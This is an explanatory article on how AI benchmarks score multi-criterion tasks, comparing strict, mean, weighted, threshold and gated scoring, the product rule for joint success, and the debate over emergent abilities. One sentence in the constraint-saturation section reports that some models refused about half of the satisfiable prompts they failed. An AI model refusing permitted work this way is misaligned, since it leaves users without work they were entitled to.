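# Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring in the measurement of AI progress

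## How a task with several requirements is scored

When a task has several requirements, partial credit gives an AI system something for each one it meets, while all-or-nothing scoring gives it a point only if it meets them all. Researchers track AI progress largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method, and many recent ones resemble office work more than exams. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. The top system, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, produced outputs that met 39.5% of a task's requirements on average and met all of them in 24.0% of its attempts.

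### Models, criteria and judges

Nearly all such systems run on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The model generates text by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Model scale usually means the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and sometimes the amount of computing used in training. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands, open files or browse the web, so its output may be a spreadsheet or a completed bank transfer.

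A criterion is one requirement that a grader can judge as met, partly met or not met. Researchers often call a criterion a constraint when the task's instructions state it. For example, a programming task might require a list of no more than 100 elements. A task's rubric is its list of criteria and the rule for combining them. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studios to rent. One criterion requires the agent to work out every monthly cost exactly and keep it under a cap. Another requires the property's own listing page to support each rent the agent quotes. Tasks in *EverydayBench* have 7.6 criteria on average, and those of Vidgen and colleagues have about four.

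A short program can check the arithmetic in the rental task, but judging whether a recommendation makes sense is harder to automate. Benchmark builders mostly leave such criteria to a large language model (LLM) judge, which receives the task, the output and the criterion and returns a verdict. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, the judge may open the input file and run code to verify a claim, and it must write out its reasoning before each yes-or-no verdict. In *APEX-Agents*, the judge's verdicts on short true-or-false criteria matched those of human experts in 98.5% of 747 cases.

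### From verdicts to a benchmark figure

To produce a published figure from a model's outputs, a grader gives a verdict on each criterion, a rule turns the verdicts into a score for each task, and the benchmark's builders average the task scores. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) set out these steps in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* for tasks in which one model takes over another's unfinished work, and most other benchmarks fit the same scheme. For a task with n criteria, the verdicts are c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, each equal to 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

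The argument over partial credit is mostly about the middle step, but choices in the other two steps also affect the result. Verdicts can take values other than 0 and 1. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a met criterion, 0.5 for a partly met one where the criterion allows it, 0 for an omission and, on some parts of the rubric, −0.5 for an error. One response in that paper met one criterion of seven, partly met three and omitted three, scoring 2.5 out of 7, or 35.71%.

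The way partial credit is averaged can change a model's score. Suppose a model meets the only criterion of one task and none of the nine criteria of another. The average of the two task scores is 50%, but pooling all ten criteria gives 10%, because tasks with longer rubrics then get more weight. *MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health coaching, avoids pooling because its questions have different maximum scores. Benchmark builders also have to decide how to treat runs that never finish. *GDP.xlsx* leaves out attempts that hit its 60-minute limit, so they don't lower the score, whereas Vidgen and colleagues count a run of more than 250 steps as a failure.

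### Five scoring rules

The strict score is the share of tasks on which the output meets every criterion. For a single task it is a product, since one zero is enough to make the whole thing zero:

task score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The strict score has many names, including full-pass rate, hard satisfaction rate and, when the agent attempts each task once, Pass@1. Vidgen and colleagues prefer it because their experts wrote only must-have criteria, so an output that misses one is incomplete. It is also easy to interpret, as the chance that the agent passes a randomly chosen task in a single run.

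Exact string match, a much older metric, is also a strict score, because every token of the answer must be right, just as every criterion must be met. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines it as 1 if the output exactly matches the target string and 0 otherwise. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that writes nonsense, and the chance of a full match shrinks roughly geometrically as answers get longer. This strictness is not always a defect, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) treats exact match as the only sensible metric for a task such as unscrambling a word, where credit for overlapping words would miss the ability in question.

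Mean credit averages the verdicts instead of multiplying them:

task score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

The mean-credit score is the average share of criteria met per task, while the strict score is the share of tasks that meet every criterion. The two are identical when each task has one criterion, and they diverge as criteria are added. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) shows this with instructions that gain one constraint at a time. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 54.5% under both rules with a single constraint on the data structure. With four constraints, it scored 42.4% in mean credit and 18.8% under strict scoring.

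Mean credit treats every criterion as worth the same, which is rarely what the author of a rubric believes. Weighted credit attaches a weight w to each:

task score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies this formula to a set of research questions, with weights from 1 for a nice-to-have point to 3 for a core finding. Its software also accepts negative weights for things an output should not do. It subtracts those penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Even with weights, 60% on one task may stand for far more work than 60% on another. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests scientific workflows, warns for this reason that its average score is descriptive and not a calibrated scale across tasks.

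A pass threshold converts credit back into a yes or no. With s for the mean or weighted credit on a task and τ for the threshold:

task score = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

At τ = 100%, this is the strict score again. *FrontierChallenge* sets its threshold at 99.9 points out of 100, only because averaging three passes of the judge can leave a complete submission slightly below 100. Huang and colleagues set a much lower threshold. Their judge scores each component from 1 to 5, and a task passes if the weighted total reaches 85% and no component scores below 3. With four equally weighted components, three scores of 4 and one of 5 are enough. They call the result a "strict pass rate" even though an output can pass with most of its components short of full marks, so the names in this literature are an unreliable guide to how strict a score is.

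A gated score keeps partial credit but makes it conditional on certain critical criteria. In its simplest form,

task score = g × s

where g is 1 if the output meets all the critical criteria and 0 if it misses any. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, use this pattern more than any other in their benchmark of professional work. In a machining task, for example, the tool must not collide with anything before the accuracy of the cut surface counts at all. A gate can also be softer. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, found that a hard gate often gave nothing to agents that had made real progress on a set of PowerPoint slides. Their own rule takes the average over the critical criteria and subtracts up to 0.3 for failures on the others, never going below zero. An agent that meets half the critical criteria and none of the rest gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

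Benchmarks mix these rules. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, applies all-or-nothing scoring to only its most important criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion graded "crux" or "critical", the two highest grades of importance. The benchmark also computes a weighted score with partial credit, which its public leaderboard does not use.

### One example under all five rules

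In this example, every task on a benchmark has five criteria, one of them critical. Model A meets four of the five on every task. Model B meets all five on half the tasks and only two, always including the critical one, on the rest. The critical criterion has a weight of 4, and the other four have a weight of 1 each. Only weighted credit uses these weights; the threshold and the gate use mean credit.

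| Scoring rule | Model A, if it always misses a minor criterion | Model A, if it always misses the critical criterion | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean credit | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Weighted credit | 87.5% | 50% | 81.25% |
| Pass threshold of 75% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Pass threshold of 85% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gated score | 80% | 0% | 70% |

On the same outputs, mean credit puts A ahead by ten points and the strict score puts B ahead by fifty. Model A does consistently well but never meets every requirement of a task, while Model B meets them all on half the tasks and does poorly on the rest. Any single figure hides one of these facts. The threshold rows are perhaps the most troubling, because raising the threshold from 75% to 85%, both of which sound reasonable, takes A from a perfect score to zero. Unlike the other rules, weighted credit and the gate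 depend on which criterion A keeps missing.

### Level, ranking and rate of change

A scoring rule can affect how high a score is, which model leads, and how fast scores rise. A rule that badly distorts one of these may barely affect another.

The pass rate is the measure most sensitive to the scoring threshold. Huang and colleagues rescored 1,463 runs at different thresholds and found that the share that passed fell from 53.86% at a 75% threshold to 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. A headline such as "agents complete a third of everyday tasks" therefore depends as much on the threshold as on the agents.

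Rankings were much more stable in the same exercise. At thresholds between 75% and 90%, the order of the 19 systems had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with the order at 85% (a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order). *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that must pass a task on all three attempts. Rankings stay close to those at its chosen threshold of 0.75 when the threshold moves by 0.05, and change more at 0.90. Individual systems' ranks can still change a lot. In the data of Huang and colleagues, one system ranks seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate, as one would expect of a system resembling Model B.

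*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports a case close to the invented one. On 25 single-turn banking tasks with eight attempts each, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5, 0.513 against 0.438, but fewer full passes, 38.5% against 42.0%. The reversal comes from partial credit, which Gemini earned on 28 attempts and Opus on only 4, as Opus tended either to finish or to get nothing. The scores are gated, so an attempt that fails a mandatory requirement gets zero. With so few tasks, the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily on both measures, so the reversal holds for these 400 attempts but is not good evidence of which model is better at banking tasks.

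If successive versions of Model A meet three, then four, then five of the five criteria on every task, mean credit rises from 60% to 80% to 100%, while the strict score stays at 0% for the first two versions and then jumps to 100%. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2 a structured summary of the earlier work instead of the most recent part of the transcript, its mean credit fell by 3.33 points, but it fully passed 67 more of the 739 tasks. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, it passed 12 more of 77 tasks at a threshold of 75%. It also passed 12 more at 85%, where it had started with only about half as many passes, and one fewer at 95%.

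That last result is probably due in part to a floor effect. This occurs when the tasks are so hard, or the rule for passing them so strict, that nearly every system scores at or near zero, which hides differences between systems. Most systems passed none of Sun and colleagues' 38 hardest tasks, yet those systems' average scores ranged from 0 to 11.2 out of 100. A single pass would have added 2.6 points to a system's strict score, so a strict score from one run per task cannot show smaller differences.

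A ceiling effect occurs when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish better models, and mean credit tends to reach that point sooner than all-or-nothing scoring. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached a mean credit of 92.76%, so a better model could score only about seven points higher. Yet GPT-5.4 missed at least one criterion on 47.9% of the tasks.

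## Why joint success comes late and then rises fast

A model such as GPT-5.4 can meet nearly every criterion and still leave almost half its tasks incomplete, because a small chance of failing each criterion becomes a large chance of failing at least one when a task has several. For the same reason, the strict score stays near zero through much of a model's improvement and then rises faster than mean credit.

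### The product rule

Suppose a task has k criteria, a model meets each with probability p, and success on one criterion has no bearing on success on the others. The chance of meeting two given criteria is p × p, the chance of meeting three is p × p × p, and the chance of meeting all of them is

strict score = p^k

Mean credit under the same assumptions is just p, however many criteria there are.

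| Mean credit (p) | Strict score, 5 criteria | Strict score, 10 criteria | Strict score, 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To pass half of its ten-criterion tasks, a model has to meet each criterion 93.3% of the time. With twenty criteria, it needs 96.6%. When the failure rate on a single criterion is low, the share of failed tasks is about k times that rate, where k is the number of criteria. For example, a 1% failure rate on each of ten criteria causes a little under 10% of tasks to fail. The same formula applies when the k items are the tokens of an exact-match answer or the steps of a long task.

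How fast the strict score rises depends on where the model already is. The slope of p^k is

k × p^(k−1)

and the slope of mean credit is 1, since mean credit is p itself. The two are equal at

p = k^(−1/(k−1))

which is about 0.77 for ten criteria. Below that point, one more percentage point of mean credit adds less than a point to the strict score, and above it, more than a point. At p = 0.5 the gain is 0.02 of a point, so the improvement is invisible. At 0.9 it is 3.9 points and at 0.99 it is 9.1. The crossing comes later as criteria accumulate, at 0.50 for two criteria, 0.67 for five and 0.85 for twenty.

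At the crossing for ten criteria, the strict score is only 7.7%. It gains fewer than 8 points while mean credit rises the first 77, and the other 92 while mean credit rises the last 23. Because both scores start at 0% and end at 100%, a strict score that lags early must rise faster later.

"Fast" here means fast in percentage points for each point of mean credit, and the rise looks different when measured in other ways. When p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the strict score on ten criteria grows sixfold, but the change from 0.1% to 0.6% would be hard to detect on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. To raise its strict score from 10% to 90%, a model must cut its failure rate per criterion from 20.6% to 1.0%, about a twentyfold reduction. The reduction is similar for five criteria (about 18-fold) and for a hundred (about 22-fold). A developer who halved the failure rate every year would need more than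 four years to get there. The climb looks sudden only if we assume that mean credit keeps gaining points at a steady pace all the way up, which doesn't follow from the formula.

### When failures cluster

The product rule assumes that a system meets each criterion independently, and real outputs often violate that assumption badly. The top system in *APEX-Agents* met 39.5% of criteria on tasks with about four criteria each. Under the product rule, its strict score would be 2.4%, but it was 24.0%.

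When only the separate rates p₁, p₂, …, pₖ are known, the strict score can lie anywhere between two limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ strict score ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ

If ten criteria each have a success rate of 90%, the strict score can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 0% if, out of ten outputs, each misses only one criterion and no two miss the same one. It is 90% if nine outputs are perfect and the tenth fails every criterion. With k criteria, the lower limit is zero until mean credit exceeds (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten criteria. A mean credit of 95% then guarantees a strict score of at least 50%, and 99% guarantees at least 90%.

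When failures share a cause, they push the strict score towards its upper limit. An agent that opens the wrong input file will probably fail most of a rubric, but this lowers the strict score no more than a single failure would. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, GPT-4o earned 42.4% mean credit on programming tasks with four data-structure constraints. If success on each constraint were independent of the others, its strict score would have been 3.2%, but it was 18.8%. The constraints cover things like the type of structure, its size and how the code processes it, so choosing the wrong structure can break several of them together.

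Differences between tasks have the same effect, even if the criteria within each task are independent. If a model meets every criterion in the easy half of a benchmark's tasks and 80% of the criteria in the hard half, its mean credit is 90%. With ten criteria per task, its strict score is the average of 100% and 11%, or 55%. That is well above the 35% it would score if it had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion in every task. The curve p^k bends upwards, so its average over unequal tasks is higher than its value at the average p.

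Variation in difficulty between tasks raises joint success, but variation among the criteria within otherwise similar tasks lowers it. If every task contains five criteria that the model always meets and five that it meets 80% of the time, mean credit is still 90%, but the strict score is 33%, slightly below the uniform case.

### The habit of reporting both rates

Mean credit alone is a poor guide to joint success. The gap between the strict score and p^k shows how much failures cluster, but researchers can calculate it only when a paper reports both mean credit and the strict score. In work on instruction following, the practice of reporting both goes back to *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which called the strict score the hard satisfaction rate and mean credit the soft satisfaction rate. Its 820 instructions are grouped in families that start with a plain request and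 add one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for Chinese films, and then for Chinese films released before 1990. A third measure counted how many constraints in a row a model could satisfy from the start of such a sequence. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the best of the 13 models, satisfied around three.

*CFBench* (2024) uses the same two rates but calls them the constraint and instruction satisfaction rates. DeepSeek-V3 met 89.0% of constraints on average but satisfied only 64.8% of instructions in full. The benchmark also reports a compromise between the two. An answer that meets every primary requirement gets half the credit and can earn the rest from the secondary ones. It must score above 0.8 to pass, a threshold *CFBench* bases on what users said they would tolerate. This means it has to meet more than 60% of the secondary requirements. DeepSeek-V3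 scored 74.0% under this rule.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

Five constraints are too few to show how joint success changes over a long range. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) extends the range to twelve with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. A typical prompt asks for a short essay that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight characters and includes three given words. The constraints come from 36 types, and a program, rather than an LLM judge, checks every one. Fifteen models from eight families each answered more than 4,500 prompts, for a total of 369,753 checks.

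The average success rate per constraint declined slowly and regularly as prompts got longer. The formula

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

fitted to prompts with one to eight constraints, predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints to within 0.2 points on average. Each added constraint left models with about 92% of their previous rate. The strict score fell much faster. It started at 70.7% with one constraint, and at eight, where models still met about 41% of constraints, they met all eight only 5.7% of the time. At twelve the strict score was 1.4%. GPT-5.5, the best model, kept its strict score above half until the seventh constraint. Twelve of the fifteen models dropped below half at three constraints or sooner.

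Structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost twice as much of their initial success rate per added constraint as lexical ones, such as a forbidden word. Even the 41% figure is based on all-or-nothing verdicts on individual constraints. A 48-word response to a prompt asking for 50 words fails that constraint, though it would earn about 0.96 on the graded score that Vasileva also records for each constraint. On the rule that no word may appear twice, models averaged 78.6% in graded compliance but passed 28.4% of the time.

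The choice between mean credit and the strict score changed the ranking far more here than the choice of threshold did in *EverydayBench*. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the fifteen models is only about 0.50. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus come first and second in both, and most of the rest move:

| Model | Rank by mean credit | Rank by strict score | Mean credit | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
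| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 2 | 2 | 67.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 12 | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 3 | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 12 | 6 | 35.6% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 7 | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro jumped from eleventh to third because of formatting, according to Vasileva. Models had to wrap their answer in tags, and Gemini did so in only 47% of its responses. When the tags were missing, the checker graded the whole response, including any visible reasoning, and many constraints failed together. Tagged answers tended to pass every constraint. Gemini's failures were therefore concentrated in a limited set of responses, and its strict score came close to the upper Fréchet bound. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same problem more severely. Llama 3.1 405B always used the tags, and its failures were spread thinly over many prompts.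 The reversal is real in the graded data, but it is poor evidence about which model handles many constraints better.

The output token limit also affected the ranking. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked second with a limit of 16,384 tokens, but tenth with the standard limit of 4,096.

### Do the rates multiply?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so joint success is roughly the product of the separate rates. The headline figures don't support this. The exact average at eight constraints is 40.7%, and 0.407^8 is about 0.08%, roughly one-seventieth of the observed joint success rate of 5.7%.

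Much of the discrepancy comes from pooling fifteen very different models. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. Differences between models have the same effect here as differences between tasks. Accounting for them makes the prediction twenty times higher, but it is still only about a quarter of the observed score.

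Differences in difficulty between constraint types can't explain the rest on their own, even though models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time and almost never hit an exact character count. If the eight constraints in a prompt are drawn at random from the pool, easy ones don't tend to appear together. The expected product of their success rates is then the average rate to the eighth power, or slightly less because no type appears twice in a prompt. The differences would raise the strict score only if easy and hard types tended to appear in separate prompts. That may happen to some extent, because the benchmark's software discards contradictory combinations, which make up about 82% of random draws at eight constraints. The published figures don't show how much this raises the score.

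The remaining factor is clustering within each model's own responses, for which there is direct evidence. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints in prompts with six of them, which implies a strict score of 40% under the product rule. Its strict score first fell below 50% at seven constraints, so it was still at least 50% at six. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of the constraints in prompts with five, which implies 33%, but its strict score was also at least 50%. In other models, refusals are one likely cause of clustering, because a refusal breaks many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

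The case for near-independence rests on correlations between pairs of constraints, which average only 0.067, where 1 would mean that two constraints always fail together. Even a correlation this small can raise joint success substantially over eight constraints, which form 28 pairs. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe equally correlated successes, it raises the joint success of a system that meets each constraint 40.7% of the time from 0.08% to about 0.5%. The reported correlations are also medians across models, so they don't reflect the few models whose failures cluster most.

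| Assumption at eight constraints | Predicted strict score |
|---|---|
| One pooled rate of 40.7%, independent failures | 0.08% |
| Each model's own rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| Each model's own rate, pairwise correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

In an appendix to the paper, the strict score is higher than it would be if constraints were met independently, at every length up to eleven constraints. The excess is 26.4 points for prompts with a single constraint, which can't be a joint effect because there is no other constraint to combine with. The prediction apparently uses success rates averaged over prompts of all lengths, which are too low for short prompts. At eight constraints, where the average is about right, the excess is roughly 4 points. This implies a prediction of a little under 2%, close to the 1.5% above.

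A cruder calculation comes closer to the observed scores than any row of the table. Assuming the single-constraint rate stays at 72% for all eight constraints gives 0.72^8, or 7.2%, and the same method stays fairly close to the observed scores at other lengths. The agreement is a coincidence, because the calculation ignores two opposing effects. Each constraint gets harder as others are added, which lowers joint success, and failures cluster, which raises it by a similar amount.

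The paper's practical advice still holds despite most of this. The positive correlations show that constraints mainly fail together. They give little sign that satisfying one constraint makes a particular other one fail, so choosing compatible pairs has no obvious benefit. In trials on three models each, asking for a plan beforehand had no consistent benefit, while a round of self-correction or five separate attempts let models handle at most one or two more constraints. The five attempts produced only about two fifths of the improvement expected if they had been statistically independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts again. This is further evidence that some prompts are harder than others for a given model, even when they have the same number of constraints.

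### When each constraint stays equally hard

In Vasileva's data, models get worse at each constraint and must also satisfy more of them. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a case in which models must satisfy more constraints but do not seem to get worse at each one. They gave 14 models conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three format constraints introduced along the way, and a program checked whether the final reply satisfied all of them. On average, models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The success rate per constraint did not decline, at 33.4%, 40.1% and about 38% respectively. Conversation length made no detectable difference either, so the models do not seem to have forgotten the earlier constraints.

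A response can score well on partial credit and still get zero under all-or-nothing scoring because of one small error. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to revise a poem in which the last word of each sentence must begin the next. It followed an unrelated rule about quotation marks and got two of the three links right. At the third link, one sentence ended in "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", so the all-or-nothing score was zero.

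The flat rate does not quite prove that constraints are as easy to satisfy together as alone. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. A task with three constraints has more ways to fail that test, so the three-constraint tasks that remained probably contain easier constraints or easier combinations. Such a filter would produce a rise in the success rate from one constraint to two. The benchmark also stops at three format constraints, and over that range Vasileva's fitted rate falls only from 72% to 61%.

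Xu and colleagues tested the product rule and found that it underestimated success, as it usually does. Every model did better than its single-constraint rate predicted, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. They attribute the excess to differences between tasks. Of the tasks in their analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 4% by all of them. The relative losses are also consistent with this explanation. Under the product rule, a strong model should keep far more of its score than a weak one as constraints are added. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 40.7% on single constraints, should keep about 17% of that score with three, and Qwen3 32B, which scored 16.4%, should keep under 3%. They actually kept 38% and 26%. The constraints in longer tasks were easier, which may partly explain why the models lost less than predicted.

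A separate set of 1,471 tasks tests open-ended requirements, such as staying in character, and LLMs judge most of them. Models met these requirements far more often, but each task has up to 20 of them. The strict score fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20, even though models still met about 84% of the individual requirements on the latter. If failures were independent, meeting 84% of requirements would give a strict score of about 6% on tasks with some 16 requirements. Only 24 tasks had 15 to 20 requirements, so the 28.3% is imprecise, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 6% and 28.3%.

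### A steep decline or a phase transition?

Image generators showed a similar decline two years earlier. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) asked eight of them for pictures of one object plus one to seven other concepts, such as a colour, texture or position. GPT-4o, which can process images, then answered one yes-or-no question per concept, and an image scored 1 only if every answer was yes. Scores fell from 83% with one added concept to 8% with seven, according to the figures that Vasileva quotes. If images met each criterion independently and at the same rate, 83% on two criteria would imply 91% on each, and about 47% of images would have met all eight. Each concept must therefore have become harder to render as more were added, unless the grading became harsher. Harsher grading may explain part of the drop, since human graders gave much higher scores than GPT-4o at seven concepts,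 though Wu and colleagues suspect that the humans overlooked mistakes.

Vasileva estimates that image models kept about 65% of their score with each added concept, and calls this a steeper decline than for text models, which kept 92%. But the image figure is based on the strict score and the text figure on mean credit. On the strict score, text models kept about 69% per added constraint. A fall from 83% to 8% over six steps works out to 68% per step, so the two declines are almost equally steep.

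The paper calls this pattern a "phase transition". In physics, the term describes an abrupt change of behaviour at a critical point, as when water freezes. Computer scientists also use it for random logic puzzles, which go from almost always solvable to almost never solvable around a critical ratio of clauses to variables. The change is more abrupt in larger puzzles. Vasileva applies the term to the widening gap between mean credit and the strict score, but acknowledges that the language models' decline is simpler and needs no interaction between constraints.

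A smooth exponential decline has no critical point. The curve fitted to the strict score falls by about 31% of its current value with each added constraint, whether there are two constraints or ten. The drop in percentage points is largest when the second constraint is added, from about 69% to 47%, and shrinks after that. The number of constraints at which a model falls below 50% is a useful summary of how much it can handle, but a different cut-off would put the "transition" elsewhere.

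An average over fifteen models could hide sharp drops that occur at different points for different models, but the best model's results show no sign of one. Its success rate per constraint fell from 98.4% with one constraint to 80.2% with eight. Even the product rule, which exaggerates the decline, gives a fall in joint success from 98% to 17% in uneven steps of 6 to 21 points. The decline is steep enough to matter to anyone who writes long instructions, but it is better described as exponential than as a phase transition.

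## Whether the metric creates sudden abilities

Vasileva described the effect of many constraints as a "phase transition", a term that language model researchers had already been using since 2022 for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether the suddenness comes from the models or from the scoring rule.

### The 2022 claim

The debate builds on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Jason Wei and 15 co-authors called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They inferred that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their plots typically show the score on a task against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The score stays at the level of random guessing while compute grows many times over, and then climbs well above it.

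"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cites a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 and two DeepMind models did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but much better at 70 to 280 billion. Much of the argument is still about these models, though they are long obsolete.

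Wei and his co-authors had already considered the metric as an explanation in their 2022 paper. Scoring long answers by exact match can make many small improvements look like one sudden one. They thought this explanation was incomplete because many of the jumps they found were on multiple-choice tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. Performance also jumped on three text-generation tasks even under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partial similarity to the correct answer.

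### A smooth curve behind the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues thought the metric explained far more than that. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model's error rate per token falls smoothly as the model gets larger.
2. Exact match and multiple-choice grading distort this smooth decline into a score that stays flat and then shoots up.
3. If researchers rescore the same outputs with a linear metric, which changes in proportion to the error rate, or a continuous one, which has no cut-off, the jump disappears.
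4. The jump therefore came from the choice of metric and not from a sudden change in the models.

They illustrate the first two steps with a simple model based on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

loss = (N / c)^α

The probability of a correct token is then exp(−loss), and the product rule gives the chance that the whole answer is correct. In the table below, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, and the answer is five tokens long.

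| Parameters | Loss per token | Correct tokens | Wrong tokens out of five | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, while exact match gains only two points from the first tenfold increase and more than 20 from each of the last two.

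In this model, a longer answer makes the exact-match curve rise later, but no more steeply on a logarithmic axis. Multiplying the loss by five has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor, here about 210, so the five-token curve is the one-token curve moved towards larger models. An apparent jump also requires the other two factors that Schaeffer and colleagues name, which are too few test questions and too few large models. A model with a success rate of 0.03% will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions. If researchers test only the models with 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, they see exact match leap from 2% to 37%.

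### Does error fall smoothly on each task?

The main evidence for a smooth decline in error comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as a power of its size, training data or compute. But that loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a theory that models learn many separate skills, each abruptly. On this theory, total loss still falls smoothly because some skills come up more often in the data than others, so models learn them at different points. A smooth average therefore doesn't show that error falls smoothly on four-digit addition or any other single task.

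Loss on individual tasks gives mixed evidence on whether the metric creates the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports the loss for six tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. On all six, the loss improved while the score was still near the level of guessing, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On the three text-generation tasks, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score began to rise sharply, so hidden progress and a real change of pace can evidently occur on the same task. Wei's published reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, describes the loss on arithmetic as slightly smoother than the score, but points to a large kink that breaks the earlier trend in the loss on transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet.

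Wei's reply also cites tasks with U-shaped scaling, on which the score gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. In the simple model above, exact match always rises when accuracy per token rises, so a falling score means that accuracy per token was falling too. The metric was therefore not hiding a steady improvement on these tasks, though they don't show how common such exceptions are.

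### Rescoring the same arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their most direct test on the GPT-3 family, because outsiders could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers tested all four on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed flat as model size increased, then jumped. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

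They also went back to exact match and generated more test questions. All four models performed above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. I find this result harder to dispute than the rescoring because it doesn't depend on a new metric. On these two tasks, the smaller models had some of the ability, but the original tests were too small to detect it.

The product rule assumes that tokens are independent, but one missed carry can make the next digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and that the error rate varies from token to token. They argue that the approximation still matches the published curves, and the roughly geometric decline supports them. The dependence still matters, because the metric has less effect when errors cluster in the same answers.

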